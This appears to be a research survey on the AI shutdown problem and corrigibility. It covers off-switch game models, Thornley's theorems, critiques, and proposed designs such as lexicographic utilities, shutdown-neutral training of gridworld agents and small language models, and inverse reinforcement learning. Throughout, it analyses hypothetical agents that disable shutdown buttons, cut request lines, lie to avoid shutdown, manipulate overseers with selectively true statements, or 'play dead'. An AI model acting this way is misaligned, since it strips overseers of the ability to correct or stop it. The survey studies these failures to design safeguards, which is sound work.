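The robot is considering a single action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

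- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who always decides correctly yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

Deferring beats the next-best option by 0.4, which is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers expected utility.

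People make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. The human allows a good action with probability 1 − *p* and a bad one with probability *p*, so deferring yields

0.6 × 2 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 1 × *p* = 1.2 − 1.6*p*.

This beats 0.8 only if *p* is below 0.25. A human who decides by tossing a coin (*p* = 0.5) gives the robot 0.4, half of what it gets by acting, because the toss carries no information about whether the robot should act.

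The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, it defers only to a human who errs less than about 5.3% of the time. At 99%, the threshold is about 0.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

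They also analysed the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is σ²*r* − |μ|*c*, where *r* measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and *c* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore defers only if it is unsure of the action's value and the human's choices track that value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended this to any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

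Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants defers more readily but is less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available to the robot. Their model also assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to study the human, and then decide for itself.

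### When the robot stops deferring

The result relies on the robot having a correct model of what it is uncertain about. Carey gives an example in which the robot's code may contain an error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. A robot with this error prefers the risky action to both the safe one and shutting down, whether the risky action's value is 2 or 54, so no instruction from the human can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with the bad outcome, the human loses 50. This is an expected loss of 2.5, which outweighs the gains from all the other cases.

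Carey found that a hard-coded shutdown command restores a positive expected value in this example, because it works whatever the robot believes. But the faulty robot will bypass the button if it can. People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, and Carey's example shows that a robot's uncertainty about human values may not provide one then. He recommends looking for designs that need only one small, verified component to be correct. The original theorem still holds, but it applies to a robot whose model of human values has no serious errors, and people have much less need to switch off such a robot.

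A robot with a correct model may also bypass the human if it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

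| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a rational user who doesn't know the code type refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This policy is optimal even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

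If the assistant could tell the user the code type, the user would run the code only when it worked, and the average payoff would rise to 2 with the assistant always deferring. Garber and colleagues confirm that always deferring is optimal when the AI can communicate fully. But partial improvements can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the user more precise information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant then defers less often. A limited increase in what the AI can tell the human can have the same effect.

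In the model, none of this harms the user, who gains when the assistant acts alone. But the user loses the guaranteed chance to say no, which would matter if the assistant also had a fault like the one Carey describes. An advanced AI would probably know many things its operators don't, so this exception could apply to much of its work.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer. First, it might not value learning, because the rule that free information never hurts holds only under certain conditions. Some decision rules for cautious agents, for example, can lead them to turn down free information. Second, even an AI that values learning might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. In the example with values of +2 and −1, a robot that puts the chance of a misleading answer above 25% acts without asking. This can happen without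 anyone making a mistake, because the choice depends on the robot's estimate of the human.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley proves that the problem extends beyond expected-utility maximisers to a wider class of agents. In the setting of his First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and these actions change only the probability of a press. Suppose this probability is 30% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 50% if it tries to cause one. An agent that prefers the future in which it stays on will try to prevent a press, because doing so raises the probability of that future from 70% to 90%. An agent that prefers the future in which it shuts down will try to cause a press. Only an agent with no preference between the two futures has no reason to interfere.

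This seems obvious, but getting from "prefers to stay on" to "will try to prevent a press" takes six assumptions. Each matters because an agent that breaks it might leave the button alone:

1. *Option set independence.* The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Without this, an agent could prefer staying on to shutting down in a straight comparison, but lose that preference when tampering is on the menu.
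2. *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. The proof compares leaving the button with tampering in several small steps, and transitivity joins them together.
3. *Monotonicity.* The agent prefers a higher chance of a prospect it likes more. Without this, it could prefer staying on and still see no point in raising the chance from 70% to 90%.
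4. *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.* Moving probability between two prospects that the agent likes equally makes no difference to it. This lets the proof swap the future that follows tampering for an equally good one that follows leaving the button alone.
5. *Backward induction.* The agent predicts what it would do later and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options. An agent that ignored its later choices would not connect the button with what it could go on to achieve.
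6. *Indifference to attempted button manipulation.* The agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. An agent with a strong enough dislike of tampering would leave the button alone even if it preferred to stay on.

Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either that the shutdown button is pressed or that it isn't, a question the First Theorem leaves open. His Third Theorem concerns agents that must sacrifice something now to influence a press later, and shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point a day for as long as it runs and values each day at 90% of the day before. Its whole future is worth 10 points, so it would give up to 2 points to cut the chance of shutdown from 30% to 10%. If it values each day at 99% of the day before,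 its future is worth 100 points and it would give up to 20. Developers have a reason to build patient agents, because patience is useful for long projects, but it also makes the agents harder to shut down.

Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to solutions. People can be confident that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button only if they are confident that it breaks at least one of the conditions. For each condition, he asks whether developers could train a useful agent to break it, and whether this would help keep the agent under control. On a first look, he finds no condition where both answers are clearly yes, though some later designs try to break one of the conditions.

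### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes its relevance to catastrophe. He argues that the theorem describes only an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down, and that a request can change those preferences. His dog, for example, prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. In the cases that matter most, people would have asked the agent to shut down, perhaps urgently.

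As in the off-switch game, a shutdown request gives the agent evidence about whether it should continue, in this case about whether a rare catastrophe is coming. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to carrying on safely, −1,000 to a catastrophe and 0 to shutdown. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, carrying on has an expected utility of 8.99, so the agent prefers to stay on. Suppose also that people request shutdown in 90% of the cases in which a catastrophe is coming and in 1% of the others. After a request, the probability of catastrophe rises to about 8.3% and the expected utility of carrying on falls to about −73, so the agent prefers shutdown.

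A request for shutdown also changes the history that the agent may care about, because tampering with the button is disobedience only after someone has made the request. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so it would violate the sixth assumption and the theorem would not apply to it.

Thornley's side has a good answer to the point about beliefs, which is that the theorem applies to whatever beliefs the agent has, including those it forms after a request. If the agent still prefers to stay on at that point, and the other assumptions hold, it will still try to prevent the button from being pressed. Whether it still has that preference depends on the −1,000 in the example. An agent whose utility counts only parcels would earn 10 points with or without the catastrophe, if the catastrophe hurt people but didn't interrupt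 deliveries. The only relevant thing this agent would learn from the request is that someone is about to switch it off.

An agent might also act before anyone can ask it to shut down. Suppose each agent could cut the line that carries these requests, but would shut down if one got through. The agent that counts catastrophes expects about 9.79 points with the line open and 8.99 with it cut, so it leaves the line open. The parcel counter expects 9.89 with the line open and 10 with it cut, so it cuts the line. Thorstad's reply therefore works only for agents that already give human catastrophe enough weight.

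Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike tampering, or to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that the special training is needed only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, and that this is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment. He points out that his dog doesn't always obey him either, but it won't eat him. The comparison slightly understates the risk from AI, because people bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years and can usually overpower them.

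Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that a catastrophic AI would be hard to switch off, since that conclusion needs a further premise about what the AI cares about. But his reply makes shutdown depend on the agent having roughly acceptable values, and researchers wanted corrigibility largely as a safeguard against getting the values wrong. His version would still offer some protection, because an agent could give heavy weight to avoiding human catastrophe and to explicit requests while getting a great deal else wrong. That is a much smaller task than specifying everything people want.

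### Which preferences training would produce

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to supply the missing premise by asking what goals training is likely to give an agent. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it met during training. In a new situation, these functions can assign completely different rewards. Suppose shutdown is one of ten new states in which the agent could stay for ever. If every way of assigning rewards to the ten is equally likely, shutdown has the highest reward only one time in ten, so a very patient agent will usually choose another state. Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal a goat or a garden snake won't have a fifty-fifty chance of stealing an unattended albino snake just because albino snakes are new. Modern AI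 systems also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. The objection seems decisive against equal likelihood, but it doesn't show that obedience to shutdown requests will carry over to new cases. In a related criticism of an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that learning what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.

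Krakovna later asked the more hopeful question of whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still accept it in a similar one. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove that it will in two cases. The first is agents that score close to the maximum on a known reward function. If all such agents shut down within an average of *N* steps in the original setting, then agents that meet a stricter standard of closeness shut down within *N* + 1 steps in any sufficiently similar setting. The second is systems such as language models, for which they prove a limit on how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change.

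The first guarantee has an exception called "playing dead". An arbitrarily small change to the setting can add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but which the agent can leave. An agent that enters this state may never shut down.

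## Can an agent be designed to accept shutdown and correction?

An agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, and Thornley has proposed a way to train such an agent. Nayebi instead designs an agent that cares directly about deferring to people and keeping its shutdown button working. This violates the assumption in Thornley's First Theorem that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so. Other researchers have proposed unbreakable rules, agents whose goal is to shut down, and agents whose only goal is corrigibility.

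### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi starts with the result that no single reward function can meet all five demands of the shutdown problem in every setting of a certain kind. In these settings, an agent can shut down and earn 0 from then on. It can also tamper with its reward, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one. Some catastrophes carry a positive reward by mistake. An agent that maximises its total reward keeps running whenever doing so is worth more than 0, tampers whenever it can, and will go through a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows.

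The result follows almost directly from the setting's assumptions that tampering increases reward and that catastrophes score well. It also doesn't show that several rewards are better than one. Nayebi's design adds five utilities into a weighted total, which counts as a single reward under the theorem's definition. The result doesn't apply to this design because Nayebi assumes that every utility stays within fixed limits, so no action can overwrite a utility with a value above them.

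The design is for a version of the off-switch game in which the agent also sends the human a message. The weights below are one example that meets Nayebi's conditions.

| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 20 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch works as well as before, down to −1 if it doesn't | 8 |
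| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if a chosen set of other goals stays as achievable as before, down to −1 if it doesn't | 4 |
| Task | from −1 to +1 for the job itself | 1 |

If this agent acts without approval, its deference score falls from +20 to −20, a loss of 40 points. It could gain at most 18 points in return (12 for truthfulness, 4 for low impact and 2 for the task), so waiting always scores at least 22 points higher. Lying loses 12 points and could gain at most 6. If any side effect loses the full 4 points for low impact, avoiding it scores higher than causing it, because the task could add at most 2.

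In general, call the weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub>, let the task score range from −B to B, and let *c* be the size of the smallest side-effect penalty. The design needs

- α<sub>1</sub> > α<sub>3</sub> + ½α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>,
- α<sub>3</sub> > ½α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>, and
- α<sub>4</sub> > 2Bα<sub>5</sub>/*c*.

Nayebi calls this ordering lexicographic. In a true lexicographic ordering, the agent would use the second criterion only to break exact ties on the first. Here the weights are finite, and the ordering holds because no lower utility can grow large enough to outweigh a higher one.

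Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact as low as possible, and only then pursues the task. This holds no matter how badly the human decides or what either side knows, so it avoids the exceptions that Garber and colleagues found in the original game. The result also tolerates small errors. With the example weights, a combined learning and planning error of 0.01 points leaves at most a 0.7% chance of a violation.

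The main drawback is that a human has to approve every action. If an agent takes a thousand actions a day and each approval takes ten seconds, its overseer spends nearly three hours a day on them. The overseer also has to decide well. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything, so the agent defers perfectly and still does harm every time. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer refuses whenever refusing has the higher expected value.

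The truthfulness utility has a gap too. If several true messages have equally low impact, the agent sends the one with the highest expected task score, given how the human overseer will react. If the task score is wrong, the agent will pick whichever facts are most likely to persuade the overseer to approve the wrong thing. Every statement would be true, but this still looks like the manipulation that the 2015 conditions forbid.

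### The same agent over many rounds

Nayebi extends the theorem to agents that act repeatedly and build helper programs designed to inherit the same five utilities. The agent maximises the sum of its scores over all rounds, with later rounds discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now.

The theorem requires that no possible gain in later rounds can make up for a violation in this one. Each safety margin (22, 6 and 2 in the example) must therefore exceed

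2 × (α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>) × γ/(1 − γ).

The example weights add up to 39, so this comes to 78γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 2 only if γ is below 1/40.

Better weights don't help much. The margin for low impact is always smaller than α<sub>4</sub>, and the first three weights are all larger than α<sub>4</sub>, so the expression above is more than 8α<sub>4</sub>γ/(1 − γ). The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, or below 1/11 if it must hold for all three margins at once. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi states that discount factors up to 1/3 are possible because designers can raise α<sub>4</sub>. But they would then have to raise the three larger weights too, which raises the bound along with the margin.

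An agent with a discount factor below 1/11 values the next round at less than a tenth of the present one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models instead set the discount factor to 1, so later rewards count in full. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work out how. Shrinking all the rewards by the same factor would not help, because the margins would shrink too.

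The proof is conservative, so some agents with higher discount factors may behave well. But patient agents have a motive to misbehave. Suppose an honest report would lead the overseer to shut the agent down for good, and a lie would prevent this. The agent loses 12 points by lying, but if it stays on, it gains 20 points for deference in every later round. At γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 180 points over a long run, so the agent lies to keep collecting rewards for deferring. At γ = 1/40, they are worth only about half a point, so it tells the truth. Designers could credit the agent with the same points after shutdown, but this would be another compensating reward, with the difficulties that Soares et al. and Carey found.

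The other multi-round guarantees are also weak. The upper limit on the chance of a violation is the agent's errors multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. Even at γ = 1/11, this multiplier is about 2.6 billion after ten rounds, so the limit is useful only if the errors are minute. The guarantee of net benefit to the human requires the task score to be at its maximum in every safe round and allows no error.

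None of this affects the one-round theorem. Designers could use it by building an agent that looks only one round ahead and including an estimate of long-term value in the task score. The agent would then have no reason to protect its future rewards, but the quality of its long-term work would depend on how good that estimate was.

### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Thornley's design drops the assumption that an agent has complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between a short run with 2 coins and a long run with 4, adding a third coin to the short run should make it prefer the short run. But people often still lack a preference between two options after one improves slightly. Someone torn between two careers, for example, usually remains torn when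 one offers another £10 a year.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorems predicting interference with shutdown all assume complete preferences. Thornley's agents have preferences only between runs of the same length. They prefer 3 coins to 2 in a short run and 5 coins to 4 in a long one, but never prefer a short run to a long one or the reverse. Cullen and colleagues count an agent as preferring X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

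Outside simple games, an agent can usually affect only how likely it is to run for different lengths of time before shutdown. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, his agents will compare options by adding up how well each would do at every possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. A delivery robot that did this would not use one parcel's worth of effort to make a noon shutdown less likely, because it would deliver one parcel fewer at every run length and the lower chance of shutdown would not count in the comparison.

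| | Parcels if it stops at noon | Parcels if it stops in the evening | Chance of stopping at noon | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 50 | 50% | 30 |
| Interfere | 9 | 49 | 10% | 45 |

An expected-utility maximiser interferes with the button because interfering has an expected utility of 45, compared with 30 for leaving it alone. The neutral robot leaves the button alone because it compares 10 + 50 = 60 for doing so with 9 + 49 = 58 for interfering. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will shut down.

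### Training for neutrality

To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, the reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*.

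Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length.

Dividing by *m* makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. The other factor penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short run ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the normal reward for choosing it again and 1.69 times for choosing the long run. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible in a run of that length. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward does both perfectly.

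They tested the reward on simple agents in a single gridworld, a game in which an agent moves between squares. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. In one of these games, the agent is shut down after two moves, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, shutdown is delayed by one move and it can reach a coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent steps on the button half the time.

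The agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the new gridworlds, depending on which of two algorithms trained them. With two lengths available, an agent scores 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each equally often, so an agent that chose one length about four times in five would score 0.75. The agents also collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they had chosen. This was 11% and 18% better than agents trained with an ordinary reward, although those agents did better on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random reduced overfitting, which is learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

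A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question offered one good and one bad option for a short run, and one of each for a long run. Training reduced the probability that Qwen put on the long runs from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. After training, both models almost never chose a bad option.

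The more informative test used a kind of question that didn't appear in training. The models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a worse result at every length. This trade raised the expected score, so a score maximiser would accept it, but a neutral agent would refuse.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
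| Share of questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to new questions. It did more than make the models more random, since randomness alone would have moved their averages toward one half. Qwen's average fell past one half, and Llama's, which was already below one half, fell further. But a neutral agent should never accept a worse result to influence its shutdown, and a Qwen model that samples its answers would still do so about three times in ten. Llama also learned something slightly different from neutrality, because it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a better result at every length. These were multiple-choice questions about described situations, so the test doesn't show what a more capable agent would do if it could actually avoid shutdown.

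Neutrality is also narrower than corrigibility. A neutral agent won't give anything up to stop its shutdown button from working, but it has no reason to repair the button, and it will damage the button if that is the quickest way to finish a job. In the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the design concedes that it gives no guarantee about helper programs, because the agent would build them whenever they looked useful at every run length. The defender adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people would probably notice the helpers because the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them. The agent might also resist a change to its goals that left its running time the same, because it has preferences between runs of equal length. If it did, its operators would have to shut it down and train a replacement.

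### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that neutrality imposes a high safety tax, the performance a system loses because of a safety measure. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two moves, or press a button and collect two coins in five moves. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 2 coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the five-move option offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one would average 50.5.

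Thorstad says the loss can be made arbitrarily high. This is true of the number of coins lost, but when there are two equally likely lengths, an agent never loses more than half of what it could have collected. With more lengths, it can lose a larger share. If an agent chooses among ten lengths with equal probability and only the longest gives it time to finish a valuable job, it fails nine times in ten.

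The 11% and 18% improvements in the gridworlds don't resolve this objection, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the best possible result for the run length the agent chose. In Thorstad's example, an agent that takes one coin in a short run gets the same full score as one that takes both coins in a long run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised that total would have to prefer longer runs.

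How much this matters in practice depends on who decides how long an agent runs. If people or fixed schedules decide, a neutral agent can work as well as any other during the time it has. Neutrality makes an agent less useful in jobs where it should keep itself running. For example, if a delivery robot treats a flat battery as a kind of shutdown, it won't make even a short detour to recharge. Designers would have to train it to treat a flat battery as a failure at the job and only an operator's command as a shutdown.

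*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that these agents also treat tiny chances of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Suppose a robot has a minute left before shutdown, with a one-in-a-million chance that the shutdown fails and it runs for another year. It can write handover notes, which earn 5 points only if it shuts down, or prepare for the extra year, which earns 100 points only if it keeps running. The neutral robot ignores the odds, compares 5 with 100, and prepares for the year. Designers could give unlikely lengths less weight in the sum, but they would have to choose the weights in advance, since an agent that adjusted them to the real odds might try to change those odds.

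Thorstad argues more broadly that whether a safety tax is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. If a capable agent would stop when people urgently asked it to, giving up half its output to guarantee this would not be worthwhile. But developers can measure the tax for a given job fairly easily in advance, whereas they may discover how likely an agent is to resist only when it does. This favours neutrality for agents that could do serious damage and whose running time people can set, and gives little reason to use it elsewhere.

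### Rules, shutdown as a goal and corrigibility as a goal

Mitchell Barrington's 2023 paper *Absolutist AI* proposes agents with rules that no amount of value can outweigh. This drops the assumption, built into expected-utility maximisation, that a large enough benefit can make up for any harm. An agent with an absolute rule against disabling its off switch would not disable it even to deliver a billion parcels. Such a rule is hard to apply under uncertainty, because almost any action has some tiny chance of damaging the switch, and an agent that refused all such risks could do almost nothing. If the rule instead allowed risks below one in a million, a thousand actions could add up to a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

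The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down. Cullen and colleagues describe how such an agent could still be useful if people arranged things so that it had to do their work to reach its goal. The agent would still have a strong preference about shutdown, but it would seek shutdown instead of resisting it. If it escaped control, it would switch itself off, which is much safer than the usual failure. But until then, it may find that frightening its operators into shutting it down is faster than finishing the job. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about giving an agent high rewards for shutdown.

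*Corrigibility Transformation* converts any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. The agent plans as if it could refuse an update without penalty, so it has no reason to try to avoid one, but it accepts the update when it arrives. The paper claims that this meets four of the five requirements of the shutdown problem and offers an extension for the fifth, which concerns new agents. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require the agent to already be pursuing human values. A weakness is that the agent plans for a future without updates, so it may start long projects that an expected update will cut short.

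Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong changed the learning process instead. In 2016, they showed that some learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible, meaning that repeated interruptions don't distort what the program learns. If operators often stopped a robot near a staircase, for example, it would not learn to avoid them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers particular algorithms and describes what they learn in the long run, so it doesn't extend to every agent people might deploy.

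In 2024, the alignment researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. Most other designs combine a task with a safeguard, and a capable agent may look for ways to weaken the safeguard so that it can do the task better. An agent with no other goal has no reason to do this, and it does useful work because its operators ask for it. But because it has no other values, it would help a malicious operator as readily as a decent one. Designers would also have to define corrigibility well enough for it to serve as a goal, which is harder than adding an off switch to a goal they have already defined.

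### Would a roughly corrigible agent correct itself?

Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. Staying on and keeping the same goals help with almost any objective, so a capable planner will keep rediscovering reasons for both. Blocking one way of resisting shutdown leaves those reasons in place, and the planner may find another. On this view, a corrigible design has to be almost exactly right, because a powerful planner will exploit any mistake in it.

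Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks that approximate corrigibility may be enough. *The Veto Variable* describes his view that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state that a system returns to after small disturbances. A roughly corrigible agent wants its operators to be able to correct it, so it should tell them about its faults, including faults in its corrigibility, and help to fix them.

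Which of them is right may depend on the kind of error. Suppose a delivery robot wants its owner to stay in control, but wrongly believes that remote software updates come from intruders. It blocks an update and reports the attempt, the owner explains the mistake, and the robot accepts the next update. Now suppose the robot has been sold but still believes that its previous owner owns it. It will accept correction from the previous owner and resist correction from the new one, however sincerely it wants to be corrigible. Christiano's argument works for errors that don't affect the agent's understanding of who may correct it and what counts as a correction.

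In the example of Nayebi's design, a patient version of the agent lies to avoid shutdown, even though deference has by far the largest weight, which might make the agent seem roughly corrigible. Yudkowsky could point out that because the agent plans ahead, even a reward for deference gives it a reason to stay on. Christiano could reply that this agent values its own acts of deferring, whereas a corrigible agent would value its operators' control. Both points seem right. The example shows that a strong incentive to defer isn't enough to produce the self-correction Christiano hopes for, but it leaves open whether training could produce an agent with the attitude he describes.

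### Learning the right signals

Some of these designs remove the incentive to resist shutdown, at least in their models. Nayebi concludes that the remaining work, estimating the five utilities accurately, is a standard machine-learning problem. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to stopping, truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved documents, and impact by how much the model's internal state changes. Nayebi says the current measures of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that agents that use software tools for hours will need richer data.

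More data may not solve this by itself. An agent's statement that it has closed all its helper programs can't be checked against retrieved documents the way the date of a treaty can. Statements about the agent's own actions matter most for shutdown, and checking them requires reliable records of those actions. Neutral agents raise a similar problem, because they have to learn what counts as shutdown. A model trained on questions about when a task ends might become neutral about the timing but still care whether its operators delete it, or it might treat a copy on another computer as a continuation of the same run.

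Specifying what it means to accept shutdown and correction is a smaller task than specifying everything people want. Engineers can define a working off switch much more easily than anyone can define a good life, and they can test many of the cases in which the switch must work. But a learned measure of deference is a proxy reward, so a capable agent may find ways to score well on it without deferring.

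## Can human values be inferred from what people do and say?

If people can't write down everything they want, a machine might work it out by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward and the program finds behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, the program observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A program that sees a courier take the long way round a school every afternoon might infer that she dislikes driving past children. If it learned her reward instead of only copying her route, it could plan a route in a new town, perhaps a better one than hers.

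To do this, the program needs a theory of how the courier gets from what she wants to what she does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this link a planner. The planner takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all her skills, habits and biases. Her behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward, and the paper proves that the two can't be separated using behaviour alone.

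### One choice, three explanations

Suppose that Bea always orders soup when the menu offers soup and curry. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for soup | Reward for curry | How she chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Soup |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Curry |
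| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Orders soup whatever the rewards are | Either |

All three explanations predict soup every time, so watching Bea order a thousand more meals won't show which is right. New menus won't help either. If she orders curry on cold days, we can adjust each explanation to fit by making the rewards or the habit depend on the weather. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the program had a full description of what she would do in every situation, any reward would still be compatible with her behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and does exactly what she does.

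Not knowing the reward can lead to large losses. Suppose the rewards for soup and curry could be anything from −1 to 1. A helper that always serves soup could lose 2 points, if soup is worth −1 and curry 1. A helper that tosses a coin to choose loses at most 1 point on average, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that an agent that knows nothing about the reward can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible one.

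### Why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help

Scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference doesn't rule out the anti-rational Bea, even though she looks contrived. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward.

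The explanations in the table are at most a few lines of code longer than the shortest explanation of any kind that fits Bea's behaviour. A few lines added to that shortest explanation apply its planner to its reward, which gives her behaviour. A few more turn that behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward of 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for everything else. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs. For example, an engineer can describe the same thermostat as maximising comfort or minimising discomfort, and neither description is noticeably longer.

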